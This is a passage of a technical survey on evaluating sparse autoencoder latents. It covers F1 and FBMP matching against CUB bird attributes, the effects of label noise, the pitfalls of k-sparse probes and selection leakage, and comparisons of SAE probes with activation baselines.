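F1 ignores the photographs on which the latent is off and the attribute is absent. Ordinary accuracy counts them, so a latent that never fires would be correct on 80 of the 100 photographs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 such scores on units from vision and language models. One test deleted a random half of a concept's positive labels, and another added random positive labels until there were twice as many. A usable score should fall in both tests. F1 fell for 94% of units in the first test and nearly all in the second, while accuracy fell for only 24% and 70%. Precision never fell in the test that added labels, and recall fell for fewer than half of the units in the test that deleted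 them.

An F1 score still depends on how common the attribute is. A latent that fires on every photograph would score 0.33 for the stripes in this example, but 0.04 for an attribute present in only 2 of the 100 photographs. The same F1 is therefore more impressive for a rare attribute.

The approach is older than SAEs. *Network Dissection* (2017) compared single units of image classifiers with regions that people had outlined and labelled. It counted a unit as on only for the top 0.5% of its values, and scored each match by dividing the area where the unit and label overlap by the total area they cover. This ratio, intersection over union, always ranks units in the same order as F1.

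Studies also differ in what they average. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations whose true features are known, uses the same on/off F1 but finds the best feature for each latent and averages over latents, whereas Klotz and colleagues find the best latent for each attribute and average over attributes. Averaging over attributes seems better for real photographs, because averaging over latents would penalise an SAE for every sensible latent whose concept nobody had labelled. The "Brazil" latent in CLIP, for example, has no effect on an average over bird attributes. However, an average over attributes doesn't show how much of the dictionary is intelligible. It also allows one latent to match several attributes, so a "yellow" latent could be the best match for yellow heads, yellow crowns and yellow throats.

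### Building a group of latents

In the example, B fires on 8 of the 10 striped photographs that A misses. If we count the pair as firing whenever at least one of them fires, it fires on 18 of the 20 striped photographs and 4 plain ones, for an F1 of 0.86. A method that allows only one latent per attribute would report 0.67.

Klotz and colleagues propose Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) to find such groups. It adapts matching pursuit, the algorithm behind the MP-SAE, to lists of ons and offs. To pick each latent it uses a more general version of F1,

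$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

which gives precision more weight than recall when $\beta$ is below 1. Their default is $\beta = 0.5$. Precision matters more here because a later latent can cover photographs that the group has missed, but no later latent can remove a false positive. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names precision and recall the other way round. That makes no difference to F1, but this F0.5 would be an F2 in their terms.)

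The procedure keeps a list, called the residual, of the photographs that still need explaining. At the start, it contains every photograph with the attribute.

1. Pick the latent with the highest F0.5 against the residual.
2. Join it to the group by logical OR, so that the group is on whenever any of its latents is on.
3. Compute the group's F1 against the original labels. If it hasn't risen, discard the new latent and stop.
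4. Otherwise, remove the photographs that the new latent covers from the residual and return to step 1, unless the group has reached its maximum size $k$.

In the example, A has an F0.5 of 0.83 and B has 0.59, so FBMP picks A. The residual shrinks to the 10 striped photographs that A missed. B covers 8 of these and has 4 false positives, for an F0.5 of 0.69 against the residual. Adding B raises the group's F1 from 0.67 to 0.86 and leaves 2 striped photographs uncovered. If the next latent covered one of them but also fired on 4 more plain birds, adding it would lower the F1 to 0.81, so FBMP would discard it and return A and B.

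A latent that fires on photographs the group already covers also scores lower, because these are no longer in the residual and count as false positives in step 1. The procedure therefore favours latents that cover new photographs.

To see why the choice of $\beta$ matters, add a latent C that fires on 16 striped photographs, including all 10 of A's, and on 4 plain ones on which B does not fire. Its precision and recall are both 0.80, so its F1 and F0.5 are also 0.80. Selecting by F1 would start with C. Suppose B fires on only 2 of the 4 striped photographs that C misses. Adding B would then bring in 2 striped and 4 plain photographs and lower the F1 to 0.78, so the procedure would stop at 0.80 with C alone. Selecting by F0.5 starts with A, then adds B and reaches 0.86. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they averaged over all 312 CUB attributes. With $\beta = 1$, the score was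 high after one latent but soon stopped rising, while lower values of $\beta$ needed larger groups of latents and tended to reach higher final scores.

The stopping rule is lenient when a group's F1 is low. Adding a latent raises F1 whenever the share of newly covered photographs that have the attribute is more than half of the group's current F1. That share must exceed 43% when F1 is 0.86, but only 10% when F1 is 0.2. A photograph in CUB has 32 of the 312 attributes on average, so a typical attribute is present in about 10% of photographs. If a group's F1 for such an attribute is about 0.2, a latent that fires at random has about an even chance of raising it.

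FBMP is also greedy. It stops as soon as the best candidate latent doesn't improve the match, without trying the next best, and it never revises an earlier choice. Checking every possible group of latents would be computationally intractable for a dictionary of thousands.

The score defined by Klotz and colleagues uses the same labels to choose the latents and to grade them, so some of it may be luck. They subtract the score of an untrained SAE to allow for this. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, instead tested an earlier OR rule on separate data. They trained SAEs on language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves, and tried to read the board position from the latents. For each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, they collected all latents with a precision of at least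 0.95 in 1,000 games, and predicted the fact whenever any of these latents fired. They then scored the predictions on 1,000 other games. FBMP could use a split like this without any other change.

### OR or AND

Klotz and colleagues' formula for the matching score combines a group's latents with AND, so the group is active only when all of them fire, but their algorithm uses OR. The formula looks like a misprint, since FBMP picks latents that cover different photographs. A and B, for example, never fire together, so their F1 under AND would be 0. The paper's test with edited images also counts a group as active if at least one latent fires. Anyone who reimplements the score should use OR, as the algorithm does.

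The difference also limits what FBMP can find. Combining a stripes latent and a belly latent with OR can't reproduce the "striped belly" example. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show a striped belly. The stripes latent fires on these 20 and on 20 birds with stripes elsewhere, and the belly latent fires on the same 20 and on 30 birds with plain bellies.

| How the two latents are used | Photographs covered | F1 |
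|---|---|---|
| Stripes latent alone | 40 | 0.67 |
| Belly latent alone | 50 | 0.57 |
| Stripes OR belly | 70 | 0.44 |
| Stripes AND belly | 20 | 1.00 |

FBMP would pick the stripes latent and stop at 0.67, although the two latents together identify the attribute perfectly.

Klotz and colleagues also suggest that groups can handle attributes with a shared component. "Yellow head" and "yellow throat" might both use a "yellow" latent, combined with other latents specific to each attribute. This again requires AND, because adding a latent by OR cannot narrow the set of photographs from "yellow" to "yellow throat". FBMP therefore helps when a concept is split into latents that each cover some of its examples, as with the three base64 latents, but not when each latent represents one component of the concept. Many CUB attributes pair a colour or pattern with a body part, so a low score may mean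 that the SAE has separated the two components cleanly.

### What the groups gained

Groups of up to three latents scored higher than single latents in all four designs that Klotz and colleagues compared, on CUB and COCO, with both CLIP and DINOv2. Some of this advantage comes from the selection method. If FBMP selects by F1, it picks the best single latent first and adds others only when they raise the score, so a group's raw score can't be lower than the single latent's. But the untrained SAE gets the same advantage, and groups still scored higher after its score was subtracted.

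The gain was larger for DINOv2 than for CLIP on CUB, where single latents scored low at every dictionary size. On COCO, the gain was smaller for JumpReLU than for the other designs. In one COCO example, for the label "horse" and a dictionary of 256 latents, three of the best single latent's four strongest images showed horses and one showed a dog. The four strongest for the FBMP group all showed horses. With 2,048 latents, both methods returned two wrong images, one of a bench and one of a dog.

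To see how large the groups become, Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20 latents for a TopK SAE trained on CLIP's activations of CUB. Half of the 312 attributes ended with at most five latents, and very few with more than ten. They infer that the SAE has not properly learned the attributes with the largest groups. The stopping rule supports this, because only groups with a low F1 can keep growing by adding weak latents. A large group is therefore poor evidence of feature splitting unless its F1 is also high.

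In a separate test, scores levelled off after three latents, which is why three is the default limit. The other half of the attributes were each matched to more than five latents, so most of these later additions must have contributed very little.

The same test compared FBMP with a naive method that ranks latents by their individual F1 and joins the top $k$. Scores are given as differences from the untrained SAE. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents on COCO, the naive score had dropped to 0.08 at $k = 10$, while FBMP stayed at 0.34. With 2,048 latents, the scores were 0.16 and 0.40. The bird example shows why the naive method does worse. It ranks the latents C, A, B. Adding A to C changes nothing, because C already covers all of A's photographs, and adding B lowers the F1 to 0.78. By the tenth latent, false positives can outnumber true positives.

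Klotz and colleagues conclude that choosing latents by the residual is essential for larger groups. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of that choice, because the naive method also has no stopping rule and must use all ten latents. With a stopping rule, its raw score could never have fallen below that of the best single latent. The result is a good reason not to join the ten best latents without checking whether each one helps, but the use of the residual may explain only part of the difference between the methods.

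### What the on/off pattern leaves out

Counting every value above zero as active gives a latent's weakest response the same weight as its strongest. For example, a latent might have values above 2 on all 20 striped photographs and values near 0.2 on 40 plain ones. As a detector of stripes, it has a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50 with the threshold at zero, but both scores rise to 1 when the threshold is raised to 1.

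Latents like this seem to be common in language models. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, report that many are interpretable only when they fire strongly. One of their examples comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. The latent fires inside Python docstrings in the top 70% of its range, and in all sorts of contexts below that. The evidence from vision is less direct. *From What to How* (2025) found that the CLIP latents with the highest peak values tend to be the clearest. But this compares different latents, so it doesn't show that a clear latent's weak responses are noise.

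An adjustable threshold would deal with weak responses while keeping the on/off comparison. Karvonen and colleagues tried ten thresholds, from zero to 90% of a latent's maximum, and the best was usually 0, 10% or 20%. This suggests that zero is often a reasonable choice or close to one. Pooled audio codes, however, need a higher threshold.

Other scores use activation magnitudes. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each score picks out the right concept for neurons whose function is known. Correlation with the raw values got 0.88 and F1 got 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that an on/off version loses information and that no single cut-off suits every neuron. The second problem may be smaller for SAEs, because the sparsity rule sets most of a latent's values to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that classifiers trained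 on on/off latents of language models did better than those trained on the model's own activations, so the on/off pattern can preserve a good deal of information.

Klotz and colleagues tested this by replacing FBMP with non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that uses the raw values. It picks the latent whose values correlate best with the residual and describes the labels as a weighted sum of the chosen latents, with no negative weights. On COCO, groups of three chosen this way were competitive with FBMP's for small and moderate dictionaries but fell behind for the largest. On CUB, the groups scored close to zero, and single latents chosen by magnitude did worse than the untrained SAE. FBMP's groups also responded better to edited images at nearly every dictionary size.

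This shows that FBMP is the better way to get a high on/off score, but it is weaker evidence that magnitudes contain nothing useful. Both the matching score and the test with edited images are defined on on/off patterns, so neither measures how well a latent separates striped from plain birds by the size of its response, whichever algorithm chose it. A fairer comparison would also score both groups with a measure that uses the raw values, or at least allow each latent its own threshold.

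Their main defence is that a latent that means one thing at low values and another at high values is insufficiently disentangled, so the score should penalise it. That seems right for a latent that fires weakly on water and strongly on stripes, but it is less convincing for properties that come in degrees. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a unit in a language model with three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The unit is easy to understand, but an on/off version can't distinguish all three. CUB also has graded attributes, such as whether the bill is shorter than, about as long as, or longer than the head. A latent whose value tracked bill length would be on for most birds and match none of the three labels well.

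It is also unclear whether SAEs could do without magnitudes. Quirke and colleagues trained SAEs whose latents are all either 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse, and a few latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning. When they weighted latents by how often they fire, ordinary SAEs were slightly more interpretable. They suspect that the information in the weak responses had moved into these frequent latents.

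### When the labels are the problem

A matching score can be low because the labels are wrong. Klotz and colleagues looked at the four photographs that most strongly activated the group matched to "striped breast" in a TopK SAE with 256 latents. All four were consistent with the pattern, but one showed it only partially and another had clearly been given the wrong label, which lowered the SAE's score even though it had detected the pattern correctly.

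Wrong labels are not rare in CUB. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) notes that each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and that some workers call a belly red where others call it rufous, a reddish brown. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph where only the bird's head is visible, but the worker has labelled attributes of its body and tail. A latent that correctly stays off because the tail isn't visible is counted as a false negative.

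A few labelling errors can greatly lower a latent's F1. Suppose a latent detects all 20 striped birds in 100 photographs and nothing else, but the worker missed 4 of them and marked 4 plain birds as striped. The labels are right for 92 photographs, yet the latent's F1 is only 0.80. If there are only 5 striped birds, and the worker missed 2 and wrongly marked 2 others, the labels are right for 96 photographs but the F1 falls to 0.60. The best achievable score therefore differs between attributes, and finding it requires checking labels by hand.

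The usual remedy is a majority vote. *Concept Bottleneck Models* gives every photograph of a species the same labels, so all crow photographs are labelled as having black wings if more than half of them originally had that label. Saralajew and colleagues found that these species labels agree with the labels of individual photographs for only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping just the labels that workers were most certain of raised agreement to only 84%, so careless labelling can't be the whole explanation. Some attributes are hidden in particular photographs, and others differ between males and females.

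Species labels remove noise but create a worse problem for matching. Every photograph of a striped species counts as striped, even if the breast is out of sight. FBMP could then reach a high F1 by combining one latent per striped species with OR, even if no latent responds to stripes. The same group could do fairly well on labels for individual photographs, but it would lose points for birds whose stripes don't show.

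Some mismatches reflect a real difference between the latents and the attribute rather than a labelling error. For "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs that Klotz and colleagues retrieved showed orange plumage but lacked the label, because the orange was on the bird's underside. The latents had captured the colour but not its location on the body. The low precision correctly reflects a poor match, even though "orange" is an intelligible concept.

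Rare attributes are also harder to match. Klotz and colleagues explain the failed match for "purple underparts" by a lack of examples, but the sparsity setting would have kept the score low anyway. With 32 of 256 latents active for each photograph, the average latent fires on 12.5% of photographs. If 1% of the birds had purple underparts, a latent that fired at this average rate and covered all of them would have a precision of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.15.

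## Training probes on the latents

A matching score treats each latent as on or off and combines a group of latents with OR. A probe is more flexible because it learns a weight for each latent and a threshold for the weighted sum. In the "striped belly" example, where FBMP stopped at an F1 of 0.67, a probe can give the on/off values of the two latents a weight of 1 each and require a total above 1.5. It then responds only when both latents are on, which gives an F1 of 1.00. But this flexibility comes from fitting to labels, so more of the score may be due to the probe rather than the SAE.

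Researchers use the word "probing" for at least four procedures, and a high score means something different in each.

### A probe on all latents

You train a logistic regression on the whole code $z$ to predict the attribute. A high score on new examples means the SAE's encoding layer preserved information about the attribute in a form that a linear classifier can read. It doesn't mean that any single latent represents the attribute, because the probe can add up small contributions from hundreds of them.

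A linear probe on the latents can beat one on the activation, even though the SAE computes its code from the activation and so can't add information. In the superposition example, the three colour directions are 120° apart. The activations for red, green and blue surround the activation for a colourless input, which is zero, so a probe for "has a colour" can't separate the coloured inputs from the colourless one with a straight line. If an SAE has one latent per colour, its ReLU makes the attribute linearly readable, and the probe only has to add the three latents.

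### A k-sparse probe

A k-sparse probe is a logistic regression that reads only $k$ latents, chosen using the labels. With $k = 1$, a high score means that one latent tracks the attribute or its opposite. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that the best latent for telling whether a historical figure is male responds to references to women.

The probe also sets its own threshold, so a latent that fires strongly on striped birds and weakly on many plain ones can still separate the two groups perfectly. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that sparse probing doesn't penalise latents for firing more often than they should.

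Larger values of $k$ make a high score easier to reach. Chanin trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features and probed for single features. At $k = 16$, nearly every SAE had a probe accuracy above 0.99, but the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, uses $k = 1$, 2 and 5 and concentrates on 1.

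The gap between a $k = 1$ probe and a probe on all latents measures how widely the attribute is spread across the latents. The gap can be large for a harmless reason, as with "striped belly", which combines two concepts that each have their own latent. Scores at intermediate values of $k$ help show whether the gap comes from a few important latents or many minor ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 512, the scores for most datasets climbed smoothly, but some jumped at a particular $k$. A jump suggests that one important latent was added to the probe, while a smooth climb suggests many small contributions.

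### A probe on the reconstruction

You can also train the probe on $\hat{x}$, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. If the probe's weights are $w$, its weighted sum is

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_i)\, z_i.$$

A probe on the reconstruction is the same as a probe on all latents in which latent $i$ must have the weight $w \cdot d_i$. Training fits only the $d$ numbers in $w$ instead of $n$ separate weights, so the probe usually overfits less, but it can't use anything the decoder discards. In the colour example it fails, just as a probe on the activation does, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

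A high score means that a probe can still read the attribute when reconstructions replace the activations. We can't use the score to judge individual latents, because an autoencoder with no sparsity could score just as well. High explained variance can't replace this probe, because a fine pattern on a bird's breast may account for only a tiny share of the variance.

Probe results on reconstructions can depend on which probe was used. Training a new probe on the reconstructions tests whether the attribute is still readable. Applying a probe trained on the original activations is a stricter test, because the attribute must also keep its original direction.

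### A probe after removing latents

The last procedure takes a trained probe, sets some latents to zero, decodes the rest and scores the same probe again. By the formula above, removing latent $i$ lowers the probe's weighted sum by $(w \cdot d_i)\, z_i$. If the score drops sharply, the probe relied on the removed latents. The attribute may still be readable from the remaining latents, but you would have to train a new probe on them to find out.

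Karvonen and colleagues use two tests that remove latents and measure the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe for a person's profession, trained on texts in which profession and gender are correlated, so that the probe also relies on gender. Removing the latents most related to gender should then make the probe better at recognising professions. In targeted probe perturbation, they train one probe per class, remove the latents most relevant to one class and check that only that class's probe gets worse. They argue for removal because it requires finding all the latents that carry a concept, whereas amplifying a few can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many.

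The idea is sound, but the two scores have done badly in tests. On the artificial data, Chanin included a perfect SAE built from the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. With ten latents removed, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when 500 latents were removed, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either score to compare SAEs. Removal could still be useful for checking one attribute in one SAE, especially with a newly trained probe.

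### Reading the scores together

The invented AUC scores below for "striped breast" show how the probes complement each other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

| What happened to the attribute | Activation | All latents | Reconstruction | Best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE gave it a latent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The SAE spread it over many latents | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
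| The SAE lost it | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| It was never linearly readable | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The SAEs in the top two rows have nearly the same scores except in the last column. So if a study reports only the probe on all latents, readers can't tell an SAE with a "striped breast" latent from one without. Without the activation column, they could also blame the SAE for missing a concept that was never linearly readable from the pretrained encoder's activations.

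### Choosing the latents

The k-sparse probe takes the most care, because the labels do two jobs. They select the latents and then train the probe. A safe procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. Keep related examples, such as clips cut from the same recording, in the same set.
2. Rank the latents on the training set only, and keep the top $k$.
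3. Fit the logistic regression to those latents, again on the training set.
4. Use the validation set for any remaining choices, such as the value of $k$, the regularisation strength or which of several SAEs to use.
5. Score the finished probe once on the test set.

With cross-validation, the ranking has to be repeated on each fold's training data, because ranking once on all the data lets the held-out labels influence which latents the probe uses.

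There are several ways to rank. The simplest is the mean difference, which both Kantamneni and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues use. For each latent, it compares the average value on examples with the attribute, $\bar{z}_i^{+}$, with the average on examples without it, $\bar{z}_i^{-}$. The Fisher score also takes the variances $v_i^{+}$ and $v_i^{-}$ of the two groups into account:

$$\text{mean difference} = \big|\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}\big|, \qquad \text{Fisher score} = \frac{(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-})^2}{v_i^{+} + v_i^{-}}.$$

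The mean difference and the Fisher score can select different latents. Suppose latent P has values around 1 on every striped bird, with a variance of 0.04, and is zero on every plain one. Latent Q is 10 on 30% of striped birds and 10% of plain ones, and zero on the rest. The mean difference is 1 for P and 2 for Q, so it selects Q, although P is a far better detector. The Fisher score is 25 for P and 0.13 for Q, so it selects P. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation before taking the mean difference would also select P.

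Both of these methods rank each latent separately, so the top $k$ may be near copies of each other. Another option is to fit one probe to all the latents together, with an L1 penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, and keep the latents with the largest weights. The latents should be put on the same scale first, because the penalty otherwise favours those with large values.

### What happens without the split

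Suppose an SAE has 6,144 latents, and none of them has anything to do with the attribute. On $n$ labelled examples, the correlation between one such latent and the labels is rarely exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $p$ such correlations is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln p}{n}}.$$

With $p = 6{,}144$ and 100 examples, the largest correlation expected by chance is about 0.4. If half the examples have the attribute and the selected latent is on for half of them, a correlation of 0.4 means an accuracy of 70%. A researcher who selected and scored the latent on the same 100 examples would report 70%, but its accuracy on new examples would be 50%. With 10,000 examples, the largest chance correlation falls to about 0.04 and the accuracy to 52%, so using separate examples for selection and scoring matters much less.

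The formula is approximate and too optimistic for rare attributes. Suppose 2 of the 100 photographs have purple underparts, and 1,000 latents each fire on exactly one photograph. About 20 of them will fire on one of the two purple birds by chance. Each of these 20 has a precision of 1, an F1 of 0.67 and a correlation of 0.7 with the labels, even though none of them is related to purple.

Choosing among SAEs on the test set causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Kantamneni and colleagues used average test scores to decide which SAEs and values of $k$ to study further, and they acknowledge that this caused a slight leak.

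### Accuracy, F1 or AUC

Most attributes are absent from most examples, which affects accuracy, F1 and AUC differently. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen example with the attribute a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Unlike accuracy and F1, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

Suppose a "striped breast" probe detects 80% of striped birds and wrongly flags 5% of plain ones. The table shows its scores on two test sets of 1,000 photographs. To calculate the AUC, we assume that the probe's outputs for striped and plain birds follow bell curves of equal width.

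| | 20 striped birds | 500 striped birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of always answering "plain" | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the set with few striped birds, the probe is less accurate than a rule that labels every bird plain, so accuracy is a poor choice unless the classes are balanced. AUC is the same for both sets, which makes it the best of the three metrics for comparing attributes of different rarity. But F1 shows a practical problem that AUC can hide. On the set with few striped birds, 49 of the 65 photographs the probe flags show plain birds.

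Ties also affect the AUC of a single sparse latent, because it is exactly zero on most examples. Latent A from the matching example fires on half of the striped birds and on no plain ones. Its AUC is 0.75 if ties count as half, although it never makes a false positive. For a comparison with matching scores, it makes sense to report F1 with a threshold chosen on validation data, together with the AUC and the share of examples that have the attribute.

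### Probes on 113 text datasets

If the latents are closer to real concepts than the activation's coordinates are, probes should be easier to train on them, especially when the labels are few or poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on language models with 113 datasets. In each dataset, the labels answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a place is in Manhattan.

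The experiments used the activation of each text's last token from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. The SAE probes were k-sparse, using only the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the classes. Five competing methods were trained directly on the model's activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the activations to their main directions of variation (PCA), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each of these five was tuned over ten settings.

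They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data and keeps the best. They measured the test AUC of that choice with the five baselines alone, then again with the SAE probes added. This test, which they call the "quiver of arrows", measures whether SAE probes are a useful addition to the baselines. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

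The harder conditions were supposed to favour the SAEs.

| Condition | What varied | How they compared methods |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver, with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver, with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
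| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these settings. They won on some individual datasets, but validation data could not predict which ones. Results for few labels, class imbalance and label noise were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with TopK SAEs. The quiver puts SAE probes at some disadvantage, since every added method is another chance to pick something that only looks good on the validation set. But SAE probes also lost on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

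With few labels, one reason may be that selecting latents also requires labels. In an SAE with a million latents, many will match a few dozen examples by chance. Under distribution shift, one case has a more specific explanation. A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The latent had a sensible meaning, but it was narrower than the label's.

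The SAE probes used only selected latents, so the study can't determine how much of the shortfall comes from information the SAE lost and how much from information it spread across too many latents. Probes did better on SAEs with a higher L0, while dictionary size made little difference. The L0 result is consistent with sparse codes leaving out useful information, but a less sparse code could also make the selected latents more informative.

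#### When pooling makes the baseline too weak

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Its SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens in the text, and its baseline probes used the maximum of each activation coordinate. Taking the maximum makes sense for a latent, which is zero until its concept appears, but much less sense for a coordinate that has no meaning by itself.

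Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect on a sample of their datasets. SAE probes that read the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of them. With max-pooling, the SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baseline a way to pool as well, by training a probe of the form

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}.$$

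The probe learns a vector $q$ that determines which tokens it attends to and a vector $v$ that determines what it reads from them. When both the SAE and the baseline could use either pooling or the last token, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. Comparisons on audio clips and image patches can go wrong in the same way, because one label also covers many activations there.

A similar dispute concerns binarized latents, which record only whether each latent is on or off. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* found that they worked better than activations, but it used only single-token baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues binarized their max-pooled latents, the probes got worse.

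All of this evidence comes from text. CLIP and HuBERT learned from different kinds of data, and predicting a bird's attributes is not much like predicting whether a headline made the front page. The results are a good reason to require a strong activation probe in vision and audio studies, but they don't show whether probes on latents or probes on activations would do better there.

### Do newer designs change the result?

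Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. Scores on the SAEBench probing tasks are also close across designs. All of the designs clearly beat a k-sparse probe on the raw coordinates, which scored 0.65, but that baseline is weak because those coordinates have no special meaning, and a full probe on the activation is much harder to beat.

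*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) describes a design that passes the activation through a learned linear transformation, then uses the same directions for detecting concepts and for reconstruction. In the main comparison, on two layers of Gemma-2-2B with 40 or 80 active latents, it clearly beat the available TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on SAEBench's 36 probing tasks. The gains largely disappeared on the 113 datasets. With a larger dictionary and 40 active latents, an existing Matryoshka SAE matched the new design at one layer and beat it at the other.

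The 36 tasks come from only a few collections of text, including biographies, product reviews, computer code and news. A design that suits one collection gains on several tasks at once, which may be why the improvement didn't carry over. The paper's review of earlier work says improved SAEs have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. Its own results don't support that, because the gains on those researchers' datasets are marginal and its baselines without an SAE read only a few coordinates of the activation.

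Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, found a somewhat larger gain on the same 113 datasets. Their design, BeFOND, finds the code for each input without an encoding layer, using repeated steps in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. With about 524,000 latents, its $k = 1$ probes had an accuracy of 0.789, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same amount of data. The difference was smaller at $k = 5$, and the order of the designs changed with dictionary size when the measure was AUC or F1 instead of accuracy. So it seems possible to improve single latents on these datasets, but this comparison between SAEs doesn't show whether any of them would help someone who can train a probe on the activation.

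### Are SAEs for discovery instead?

A common reply is that SAEs were never meant to beat supervised classifiers. An SAE might reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe can't find because it is trained on labels. Peng and colleagues defend this view in a 2026 position paper, which Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues cite as a counterpoint to the negative results.

The reply is right that the probing contest supplies the baseline with labels for the concept in question, and so removes the situation in which an SAE would be most useful. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only a little. But the reply also needs evidence that SAEs are good at discovery, and two of Kantamneni and colleagues' case studies come close to testing this.

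One case concerned a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text also fired on sentences labelled "grammatical", such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels, so the latent had led the researchers to a real problem with the labels. However, they later found that an ordinary logistic regression on the activations revealed the same problem, including the same tobacco sentence.

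The latent and the logistic regression had about the same accuracy when measured against the corrected labels for all sentences. The latent did better on the mislabelled sentences, but this doesn't show that it benefited from being learned without the wrong labels. A classifier that agrees less with the original labels automatically does better on sentences where those labels are wrong.

The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. One of the best latents fired mainly on full stops. It could help tell the two groups apart because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A high probe score on this dataset may therefore show very little about the SAE or the language model. Again, a baseline could have revealed the difference in endings. When the researchers ran the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded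 most strongly to punctuation.

In both cases the SAE came first and the baseline matched it once the researchers knew what to look for, which gives the reply some support. An SAE also provides many separate latents to inspect, rather than a probe's single direction. But the researchers used the labels to decide which latents to examine, so neither case was discovery without labels. Descriptions of latents can also be wrong. One latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

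A fairer test would hide the labels from the people naming the latents. With CUB, they could name each latent from the photographs that activate it most, then check the name against the 312 labelled attributes or new photographs. They could do the same with a simpler method, such as clustering the activations, and compare how many correct and useful concepts each method finds.

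## Setting baselines and comparing designs on equal terms

Suppose a study reports that an SAE's best latents match CUB's attributes with an average F1 of 0.35. To judge that number, you need to know the scores of an SAE that has learned nothing (the floor), a supervised classifier on the same activations (the ceiling), and a simpler method that doesn't use an SAE (the rival).

### Floor, ceiling and rival

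The floors in use differ in what they randomise, so beating one of them rules out a different explanation for a match.

| Floor | What is random | Explanation that a clearly higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which images have the attribute | The match is luck |
| Random activations | The whole code | The match is luck |
| Untrained SAE | All the SAE's weights | Random directions would match as well |
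| SAE with frozen random parts | Some of the SAE's weights | Training the other weights would be enough |
| SAE trained on a randomly initialised network | The network under study | Simple properties of the input, such as colour, would be enough |

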